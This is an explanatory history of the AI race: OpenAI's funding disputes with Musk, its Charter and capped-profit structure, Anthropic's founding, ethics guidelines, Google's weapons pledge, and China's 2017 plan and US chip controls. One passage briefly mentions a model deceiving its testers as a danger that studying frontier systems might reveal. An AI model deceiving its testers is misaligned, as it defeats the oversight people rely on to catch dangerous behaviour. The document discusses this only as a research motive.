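OpenAI soon found that it couldn't compete on ideas alone. Ilya Sutskever, another of its founders, explained why in two emails in the summer of 2017. Companies with big clusters of chips could once run more experiments than universities, but not larger ones, so a small laboratory could keep up. Engineers had now learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000. He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", although Altman had written in his 2015 draft of the launch announcement's opening that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

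Donations would not pay for this, so the founders discussed a for-profit company. Musk saw a news report about China's new AI plan as perhaps "another reason to change course". He asked for more than half of the shares, the title of chief executive and initial control of the board, though he expected his share of the board's votes to fall to about a quarter as it grew.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they could not accept his terms. They shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and for that reason thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could "become a dictator" if he chose to. In the same email they asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and admitted that the prospect of making money had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a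 firm commitment to stay.

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Shortly before, he had written that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that only Tesla, his car company, could hope to fund a serious competitor. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Tesla, warned him that a laboratory that could not keep up but continued to publish its research might be "making things worse", because Google could immediately copy every advance at a much larger scale.

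OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* gives the company's version, in which everyone had agreed on a for-profit and the talks failed when the others refused to give Musk full control. The emails support this fairly well, but they are not a neutral record. The two sides in a lawsuit chose most of what became public, many passages are redacted, and the founders often settled things by phone. The admission about financial return is probably the most trustworthy part, because it reflects badly on the people who wrote it. It means that competition with Google wasn't the only pressure on them.

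### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of its principles. In its best-known passage, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

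This was a serious answer to the problem in the 2013 model. In that model, the leader cuts safety only because a runner-up might overtake it, so a runner-up that credibly drops out lets the leader take every precaution. Dropping out would also have cost OpenAI's investors a lot, and the company later told them it might merge with such a rival even if they received nothing.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI. Its founders thought DeepMind was the laboratory most likely to build AGI first, and they had started OpenAI because they didn't trust DeepMind to be in charge. The promise therefore probably did not cover their race with DeepMind. Until a trusted rival got within two years of AGI, the Charter committed OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy would not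 be enough.

The founders may have found this easier to accept because they expected safety to be solved soon. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve it "at least in broad strokes" within three years. He added that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

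The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but the principles the company issued in April 2026 do not repeat the promise (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). In them, OpenAI foresees working with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it names no trigger like the Charter's.

### The capped-profit company and Musk's lawsuit

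In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed "billions per year immediately". Three months later OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. In his draft of the announcement, Altman explained that spending on computing power was growing exponentially across the field and that a nonprofit had not been able to raise enough to keep up.

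The draft also listed several safeguards. The nonprofit's board would control the company. Only a minority of board members could own a stake in the company, and those members could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. All investors and employees would have to sign a statement that the Charter came first. Investors' returns would be capped, and the nonprofit would own anything above the cap.

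In early 2018 Altman had been considering capping investors' returns at 50 times their investment. The cap for the first investors ended up at 100 times, so someone who put in $10 million could make $1 billion before it had any effect. It would not have cost Thiel and DeepMind's other early backers anything, since they had earned a return of 5,000%, or 50 times their money, when Google bought the company. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments ever, which was the case it was designed for. If OpenAI was less successful than that, its investors had the same reasons to hurry as investors in any other company.

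Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had seen "no alternative" to the new structure, given how much capital OpenAI needed. That was true only for a laboratory determined to stay at the frontier. A nonprofit that did only safety research would have needed far less money, but the founders had ruled this out in the Charter. By the time OpenAI restructured again and gave up the cap, it had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

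Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had used money he gave to a charity to build a business for their own enrichment. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the law gave him three years to sue, and he had filed four years after his last contribution. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

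The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the time limit for suing ended the case first. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a competing business should count against him. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict leaves open whether a court would hold an AI company to the promises it made as a charity, though it suggests that a donor who waits too long to sue can lose the chance to find out.

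### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

In February 2019, shortly before it set up the capped-profit company, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a passage). GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of believable prose. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce spam and false news, so it first released only a small version. It then released three larger versions, ending with the full model in November.

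The staged release gave researchers some time to look for misuse, and it gave OpenAI practice in holding a model back. But OpenAI could not make others wait, and in August two young researchers from Brown University published a model of the same size that they had built themselves. Some critics also accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman has since said that the fears about GPT-2 were overblown but led OpenAI to adopt "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing each model as it is developed so that society can adapt gradually. He has a commercial interest in drawing that lesson, because the policy also brings products to customers sooner. Still, he is right that a warning about a fairly harmless model makes the next warning harder to believe.

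Dario Amodei led the work on the successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2020. He thought the deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and several coworkers asked the board to remove Altman, and left when it did not. In 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic, which planned to build AI under much tighter controls.

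Anthropic has argued that safety research needs frontier models. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving its testers, may not appear in weaker systems. Some safety methods also need capable models to work, such as having one AI system check the output of another. A researcher who studies only small models could spend years on problems that turn out not to matter. OpenAI has made a similar argument. *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models, and adds that safety progress should speed up relative to capability progress.

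The argument supports giving safety researchers access to the best models more strongly than it supports founding another company to build and sell them. But in 2021 no law required frontier companies to let outsiders examine their models, so researchers who wanted to study them mostly had to work for a company in the race or start one. Because the frontier keeps moving, a laboratory that enters the race for this reason has to keep paying to develop new models.

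### "Someone will build it, so better us"

The founders of all three companies reasoned in roughly the same way. They believed that somebody would build powerful AI, that whoever did so first would have a great deal of influence over what happened next, and that they would be more careful than the others, so they should try to be first.

There are good arguments for safety-minded researchers building AI themselves. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and Baidu were already bidding tens of millions of dollars for three people, and none of these companies would have stopped because a few worried researchers stayed out. If everyone who takes the danger seriously refuses to work on AI, people who don't take it seriously will build it. OpenAI's founders had good reason to doubt that DeepMind could keep control of its own technology, as its failed talks with Alphabet later showed. A company at the frontier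 can also show governments what the technology does, which outside critics often can't.

But the conclusion follows only if the newcomer's care outweighs the pressure it puts on everyone else. Suppose that the chance of disaster is R if a careful group stays out. If it enters, it has a probability p of winning, with a risk of r. Otherwise one of the others wins, and their risk has changed to R′ because of the extra competition. Entering makes the world safer when

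p × (R′ − r) > R′ − R.

Suppose the risk is 20% without the newcomer, and its arrival raises the others' risk to 25% while its own is 10%. It then needs a better than one-in-three chance of winning for its entry to reduce the overall risk. If the race lowers its standards and its own risk rises to 15%, it needs a better than even chance. If its risk reaches 20%, the level the others started at, no chance of winning is high enough to justify entering. But if the newcomer's example makes the others more careful, so that their risk falls below 20%, it may do good even if it never wins, which is the hope behind a race to the top.

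OpenAI's founders thought their chances were low. After Karpathy's warning in 2018, Musk wrote that even with Tesla's help, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero. He turned out to be far too pessimistic, but by his own estimate, founding OpenAI made sense only if it would hardly speed up other AI companies or would improve their behaviour.

There is little sign that the founding of OpenAI slowed anyone. DeepMind responded with counteroffers, and the two laboratories bid up each other's salaries. Hassabis lost whatever chance he'd had of keeping the leading researchers in one team. Microsoft, which had lost the auction for Hinton's company, got a new way into the race by funding OpenAI. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot.

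The evidence on whether these companies raised standards at other companies is more mixed. In 2018 Brockman claimed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a body through which companies discuss responsible practice, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman was a rival and may have been wrong about the motive, but if he was right, the two companies were competing a little over who looked more responsible. A better example came in 2023, when Anthropic published a frontier safety policy and other companies then wrote their own. But OpenAI's Charter and nonprofit board did not prompt Google to give DeepMind an independent board.

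The newcomers' own standards also slipped. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no obligation to make money, but within four years it had taken on investors because it could not otherwise afford to compete. This is how one would expect competition to erode a company's precautions. The founders' disputes over control and equity surely played a part too, so Google's lead was not the only cause.

No one can know how the decade would have gone without OpenAI. Google, Facebook and Baidu would presumably have kept improving their models, perhaps more quietly, and a public that learned about AI later would have had less time to demand rules. Still, the clearest effect of each new company founded on safety was to add another competitor to the race. Any group that trusted itself more than the current leaders could use the same reasoning to justify joining. Amodei's group acted on its doubts about OpenAI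 much as OpenAI's founders had acted on theirs about Google, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. That year Anthropic, which needed money for larger models, accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

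## Ethics principles in place of rules, 2015–2021

The private safeguards at DeepMind and OpenAI took the place of laws that most experts did not yet want. In 2015 and 2016, leading researchers and the American government advised against regulating AI in general. Over the next few years, companies, governments and universities wrote dozens of lists of ethical principles, none of them binding. Google wrote its list in 2018 after a staff revolt, and the list's later history is a good test of how well such promises hold up under competition.

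### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng built AI at Google before he became chief scientist at Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working on the problem of evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years but which nobody could usefully tackle now. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He worried more about jobs, and he repeated both points at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

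Ng was right that the programs learned inefficiently, but companies later got much further than he expected by giving neural networks even more text and computing power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe. Some killer robots, or weapons that choose and attack their own targets, were also much nearer to existing than Ng's comparison suggested. In *What if*, Russell (2015) contrasted commentators who ridiculed such weapons as science fiction with better-informed bodies such as Britain's Ministry of Defence.

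In 2016, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, for which a panel of 17 experts, three of them from companies, considered how AI would change a typical North American city. The report gives their consensus that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", because AI had no clear definition and its risks differed greatly from one field to another. American agencies already oversaw medical devices, drones and automated trading, and the panel wanted them to adapt their rules and hire people who understood AI. It warned that without such people, officials might block a promising product, or approve a dangerous one because they relied on the industry's assurances.

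The Obama administration reached a similar view a month later. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) drew on 161 public comments and reported a general consensus among them that broad regulation "would be inadvisable at this time". The council thought that general AI was at least decades away and that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government needed almost the same policies whether or not those fears were justified: address current security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worried about superintelligent machines for years, called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

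The best argument for waiting starts from a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. People usually use this dilemma to argue for acting early, but a law can become entrenched too. A parliament that legislated in 2016 would probably have written its rules for driverless cars, drones and credit scoring, and missed chatbots. Delaying useful products also harms people. The White House council expected automated vehicles eventually to prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads each year, so a clumsy rule that held them back could have killed more people than it saved. OpenAI later said that ordinary regulation might work less well for AI, because the technology changes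 quickly and developers know far more about it than regulators do.

### What the argument overlooked

The AI100 panel assumed that AI would remain specialised, with each application requiring "years of specialized research and careful, unique construction". If so, the agency responsible for each industry could keep up. But a single general-purpose model can give medical advice, write software and tutor children, and its developer may fall under none of these agencies. The panel saw a smaller version of this problem in software components used in many products. It thought that holding every component maker to the standards of the most critical uses would be impractical, and that allowing unregulated components in safety-critical products would be unwise, but the only solution it offered was more expertise in government.

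Not knowing enough is also a reason to collect information, which a law can require. The White House council observed that airlines had ways to share incident data, while the car industry had no comparable system and consistently reported only fatal accidents. The American road-safety regulator did not order companies to report crashes involving automated driving until June 2021. A duty to report accidents and test results would have produced evidence sooner, and it would have been easy to repeal.

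The panel's own advice was close to this. AI100 cited a study of privacy law which found that strict, detailed rules in France and Spain led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, it found, vaguer goals combined with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement made companies take more responsibility for privacy. The study supports this second kind of law, rather than no law. In the following years, American AI policy mostly had vague goals without the enforcement.

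There is little sign that fear of losing a race motivated this advice, though the panel did warn against rules that would drive innovation abroad. It also reported that Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied against being designated as critical to the economy, because that might lead to regulation and slow their products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) says the idea that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race dates mainly from the years since 2022. That is a different argument, because people who accept it will resist rules even after evidence of harm emerges.

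### Asilomar and the promise not to race

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought researchers and company leaders together at Asilomar in California. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they wrote a set of principles. The organisers drew up a list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the participants. Small groups then rewrote it at the meeting, and everyone voted on each version. At least 90% of those present supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

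The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". *Asilomar AI Principles* also opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons and advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, since experts disagree. That last principle contrasts with the White House's confidence three months earlier. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed the list but disliked the principle about AI's capabilities because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might be imminent, and so distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI.

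Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both signed, so the heads of research at two rival laboratories had publicly accepted that racing could make AI less safe. But the principle doesn't define corner-cutting or assign anyone to look for it. For *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers about the principle. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought it would be "quite difficult to police". John Havens of the engineering association IEEE was more hopeful, because he expected careful companies to make better products and earn more trust. The same article quotes Musk saying that companies "kind of have to race" or their competitors will crush them.

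Under Askell and colleagues' model, a promise like this does not change the payoffs. It could still raise each laboratory's trust that the others will be careful, but only if each can check whether the others keep the promise.

### What the guidelines contained

By 2019 there were enough AI ethics guidelines for researchers to study them as a group. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 documents in which organisations set out principles for ethical AI, excluding academic papers and laws. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, each document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The researchers coded the documents by hand and identified 11 themes.

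Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared fewer documents in more detail. He chose 21 that covered the field broadly and mattered internationally, including the White House report, the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's Charter. Unless a document was very short, he counted a theme only if at least a paragraph discussed it. The two studies divided up the themes differently, but several are close enough to compare:

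| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 81% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety | 71% | 71% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% |
| Solidarity | 7% | 48% |

Some of the differences come from the categories, since Hagendorff counted inclusion and social cohesion together with solidarity. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents converged on the first five themes but differed substantially over what those themes meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice. For instance, two companies might both promise fairness when one means equal error rates for every group and the other means that its software ignores race. A follow-up for the Council of Europe (2020) reviewed 116 documents and found no principle common to all of them and few authors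 from the global South.

According to Hagendorff, the most popular themes were ones with a technical fix, such as software that checks a model for bias. Only one of the 21 documents dealt with democratic control of AI, and only one with hidden problems such as energy use and badly paid data labelling. Two mentioned protection for whistleblowers. None discussed the influence of companies that pay for university research. Hagendorff also writes that none discussed existential threats, which seems wrong, because one of the Asilomar principles in his sample calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

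Hagendorff's main complaint was that breaking a guideline had almost no consequences. He quoted the sociologist Ulrich Beck, for whom ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". He also cited an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional software developers decided what to do in eleven scenarios. Only some of them saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional body, and it made no statistically significant difference to their answers. Showing people a code once in a survey is a weak test of what it could do inside a company that enforced it, but few of the AI guidelines were enforced either.

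### Google's principles, from Maven to the end of the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, the company said that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google leave the project and promise never to build technology for warfare, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and within a week its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles.

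Google's AI principles set out seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. One was weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and another was surveillance that violates international norms. Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Unlike most guidelines, the principles included a promise specific enough that outsiders could tell if the company broke it.

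In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. Hagendorff treats the withdrawal from Maven as an exception to companies' usual economic behaviour, but adds that Google may have acted as much from fear for its reputation as from conscience. Google also risked losing researchers to its rivals, so in this case competition encouraged restraint. The Pentagon continued Maven, however, with other contractors.

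On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight members to advise it on applying the principles. Over 2,500 employees called for the removal of one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to the head of a drone company, and one member withdrew. On 4 April, before the council had met, Google dissolved it, saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment". The council would have met four times a year and had no power to stop a product, so it was weaker than the board that DeepMind's founders had negotiated in 2014. The dispute over its membership seems to explain its collapse better than pressure from rivals does.

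In 2020 the dispute was about Google's own research. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, had written a paper with several colleagues and outside academics on the risks of very large language models, including the energy needed to train them, the bias in datasets too large for anyone to check, and how easily fluent text can mislead people. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it.

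Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and how they had reached their decision, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also wrote to an internal group of colleagues, criticising the company's record on diversity and advising them to stop putting effort into diversity work. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her message to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. The two sides agree on much of this, but Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

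Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper was submitted for review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying and Google respected her decision to leave. Her team replied that the company had never applied the two-week rule consistently, and that many papers went through with a day's notice or less. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest. Pichai apologised for the way her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, but did not accept that Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of its systems. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

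Google already used language models in its search engine and was building larger ones, so it had a commercial interest in how its researchers wrote about them. But no public evidence shows that a rival's progress influenced the decision, and the argument over her conditions and her message was at least partly an ordinary dispute between a manager and her employer. More generally, a company's in-house critics have limited independence because the company can decide what they publish, even if it has adopted a list of principles.

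Competition is much easier to see in the last episode. On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and removed all four exclusions, including the one on weapons. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Hassabis, who had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, explained the change in a joint post. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In the new text, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

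There is a reasonable case for dropping the pledge. If authoritarian states are going to build military AI anyway, democracies may be safer if their best engineers help to defend them, and many people who opposed Maven in 2018 saw the matter differently after Russia invaded Ukraine. The timing suggests commercial reasons too. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta and Anthropic both opened their models to American defence agencies. If Google had kept its pledge, it would have left this market to its rivals. Abiri argues that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up government regulation, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The same doubt applies to a company that gives up a safeguard to stay ahead.

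### What researchers thought

The White House council attributed its long timelines to expert consensus, and surveys from the period partly support this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises three. In the first, 21 attendees at a 2009 conference on general AI gave a median forecast of 2045 for superhuman AI. In a larger survey, every group's median forecast for human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050. The third, led by Katja Grace, received 352 replies from researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Their median forecast for AI that does every task better than human workers was 2061, although Asian respondents expected it more than 30 years sooner than North American ones.

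The medians matter less than the 10% chance Grace's respondents gave of such AI arriving within nine years, or by about 2025. Governments routinely prepare for floods and epidemics that are less likely than that. But the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the median was more than 70 years later.

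Researchers were also more concerned about safety than the comparison with Mars suggests. In Grace's survey, 48% thought society should give safety research higher priority, and only 12% thought it should give it lower priority. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, 68% favoured higher priority. Most also wanted laboratories to review research for possible harms before publishing it. They trusted international and scientific organisations most to manage AI in the public interest, and had little trust in national militaries. A majority strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics, a distinction similar to the one Google made in 2018.

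A survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, again led by Grace, found that 70% wanted safety to have a higher priority. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey only a year earlier. By late 2023 several famous researchers had publicly warned of extinction, but a large majority had already supported more safety research in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

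Between 15% and 21% of those invited answered these last three surveys, and people who care about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply. Respondents who wanted more research also did not necessarily want a law, which these questions mostly did not ask about. Still, their answers contrast with the work researchers published. By Silva's count, hardly any conference papers in 2020 were about safety. Many researchers apparently thought someone should do more of this work, while their employers and career incentives favored other work.

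### Ethics washing, or a first draft of the law

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language to avoid regulation. Hagendorff accuses the industry of using its guidelines to suggest to legislators that companies can govern themselves and that specific laws are unnecessary. He points to the Partnership on AI, whose members can cite their membership whenever someone proposes binding rules. He also found that Google's calls for laws were vague. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group, called the group's own 2019 guidelines ethics washing. They had replaced his proposed "red lines" with softer wording.

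Proving the charge would require evidence that legislators held back because of the guidelines, and such evidence is hard to find. Governments had other reasons to wait, as AI100 and the White House council show, and might have passed no more laws even if companies had said nothing. Principles also did not prevent rules where the evidence of harm was clear. In 2018, researchers including Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Several American cities then barred their own agencies from using facial recognition, beginning with San Francisco in 2019.

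Some principles did become law. The EU's AI Act takes its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, which had written one for its 2019 principles, and the Act's preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines. Many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, record-keeping and transparency, are more precise versions of themes that recur in Hagendorff's table. Years of arguing over guidelines had given legislators a vocabulary and some idea of what companies could accept. This is probably the best defence of the guidelines, but it is weaker for those that companies wrote for themselves, since Google could delete its weapons pledge in a day.

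Most of the themes that became law were ones a single company can satisfy, by documenting a model or putting a person in charge of it, but avoiding a race requires competitors to act together. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar principles, including the one on races, in a non-binding resolution. Laboratories that followed that principle by agreeing to release models more slowly might have broken competition law.

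## China's 2017 AI plan and the American response

Six months after researchers at Asilomar endorsed a principle against racing, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies and officials soon cited the plan as proof that the two countries were in a race, and the risk of losing to China became one of the most common American arguments for light regulation. Specialists still disagree about whether China has been in the kind of race that American officials describe.

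### The plan and its timetable for laws

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It wanted to "build China's first-mover advantage" in what it called a new focus of international competition. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its goals for three dates:

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | In step with the most advanced countries | World-leading in some areas | World-leading overall, with China the main centre of AI innovation |
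| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Laws and ethics | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of AI laws and norms, and the ability to assess and control AI's security | More comprehensive laws and norms |

Foreign commentators paid much more attention to the goal of leading by 2030 than to the last row. The council wanted research into who is liable when AI causes harm, how to protect privacy, and how to trace a system's actions to someone accountable. Regulators would supervise the design and use of algorithms, starting with fields such as driverless cars and service robots. Safety law was partly meant to speed up adoption, since it would "lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". The Obama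 White House had advised against broad AI regulation in 2016, whereas the Chinese government planned to write AI laws from the start, though it listed them after the industrial goals at every stage.

The council's reasons for hurrying looked much like the American ones. It wrote that the major developed countries already treated AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and the White House had published AI reports nine months earlier. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the world's best Go player, in China. The council also wanted the military to adopt new AI quickly, which gave American officials reason to worry. But none of the goals with target dates concerned AGI, and the council admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

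### How companies used the rival

OpenAI badly needed money in 2017. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a *New Yorker* report cited in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article critical of the race narrative. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". No evidence of such a project has become public. Two years earlier, Altman had compared his own plan to found OpenAI to the Manhattan Project.

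Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. Although the scandal did not involve China, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He accepted that companies should ask users for special consent to use face recognition, but warned that if Americans could not innovate in such areas, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photograph of his notes showed that if a senator suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

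Military suppliers made a more direct pitch. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang's warning could be true even though his company stood to profit from it, and the Pentagon would surely have bought AI without his advice. Zuckerberg and Altman are harder to defend, because Zuckerberg was answering for his own company's failure and Altman apparently described a project that nobody has found.

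### Light regulation at home

On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. He told federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and to give researchers more access to government data and computing power, but he provided no new money. He also ordered a plan to protect the American advantage from strategic competitors and foreign adversaries, which most readers would have understood to include China, though the order did not name it.

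Under the same order, the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies for the president, issued final guidance on regulating AI in November 2020. Agencies had to avoid steps that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", compare a rule's costs with its benefits, and consider whether they needed a rule at all. They also had to consider fairness, transparency and safety. Each was supposed to publish a plan by May 2021 describing its powers over AI. In 2022, researchers at Stanford found that nearly nine in ten of the agencies they examined had not published one.

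Competition with China explains only part of this. The preference for light, industry-by-industry rules goes back to the expert advice of 2016, before the Chinese plan existed, and competition mainly gave officials a patriotic reason for a policy they already favoured. The missing reports suggest that many agencies also lacked the staff or interest to regulate AI even lightly.

Fear of China had a clearer effect on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era. It called for more federal research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The commissioners also asked for better testing of military AI and wanted Russia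 and China to join the United States in promising that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But the safeguards they proposed were mostly for the government's own systems, not for the models that companies were building. Several commissioners held senior jobs at companies that sold AI or computing to the government.

### The chip controls and their reversals

On 4 October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles against unsafe and discriminatory systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The strictest American AI rule of that year therefore limited what China could buy, while leaving American companies free to build what they liked. This was partly because the president could already control exports,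 while strong rules for American developers would mostly have needed an act of Congress.

The department justified the controls by citing China's military and its surveillance of its own people. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had described a wider aim in September, saying that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips. Transformer writes that concern about AGI also played a part. The officials behind the policy included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the national security commission.

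The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading designer, sold versions with slower connections in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test, which restricted the slower versions too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the licensing requirement to most of the world to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips through third countries.

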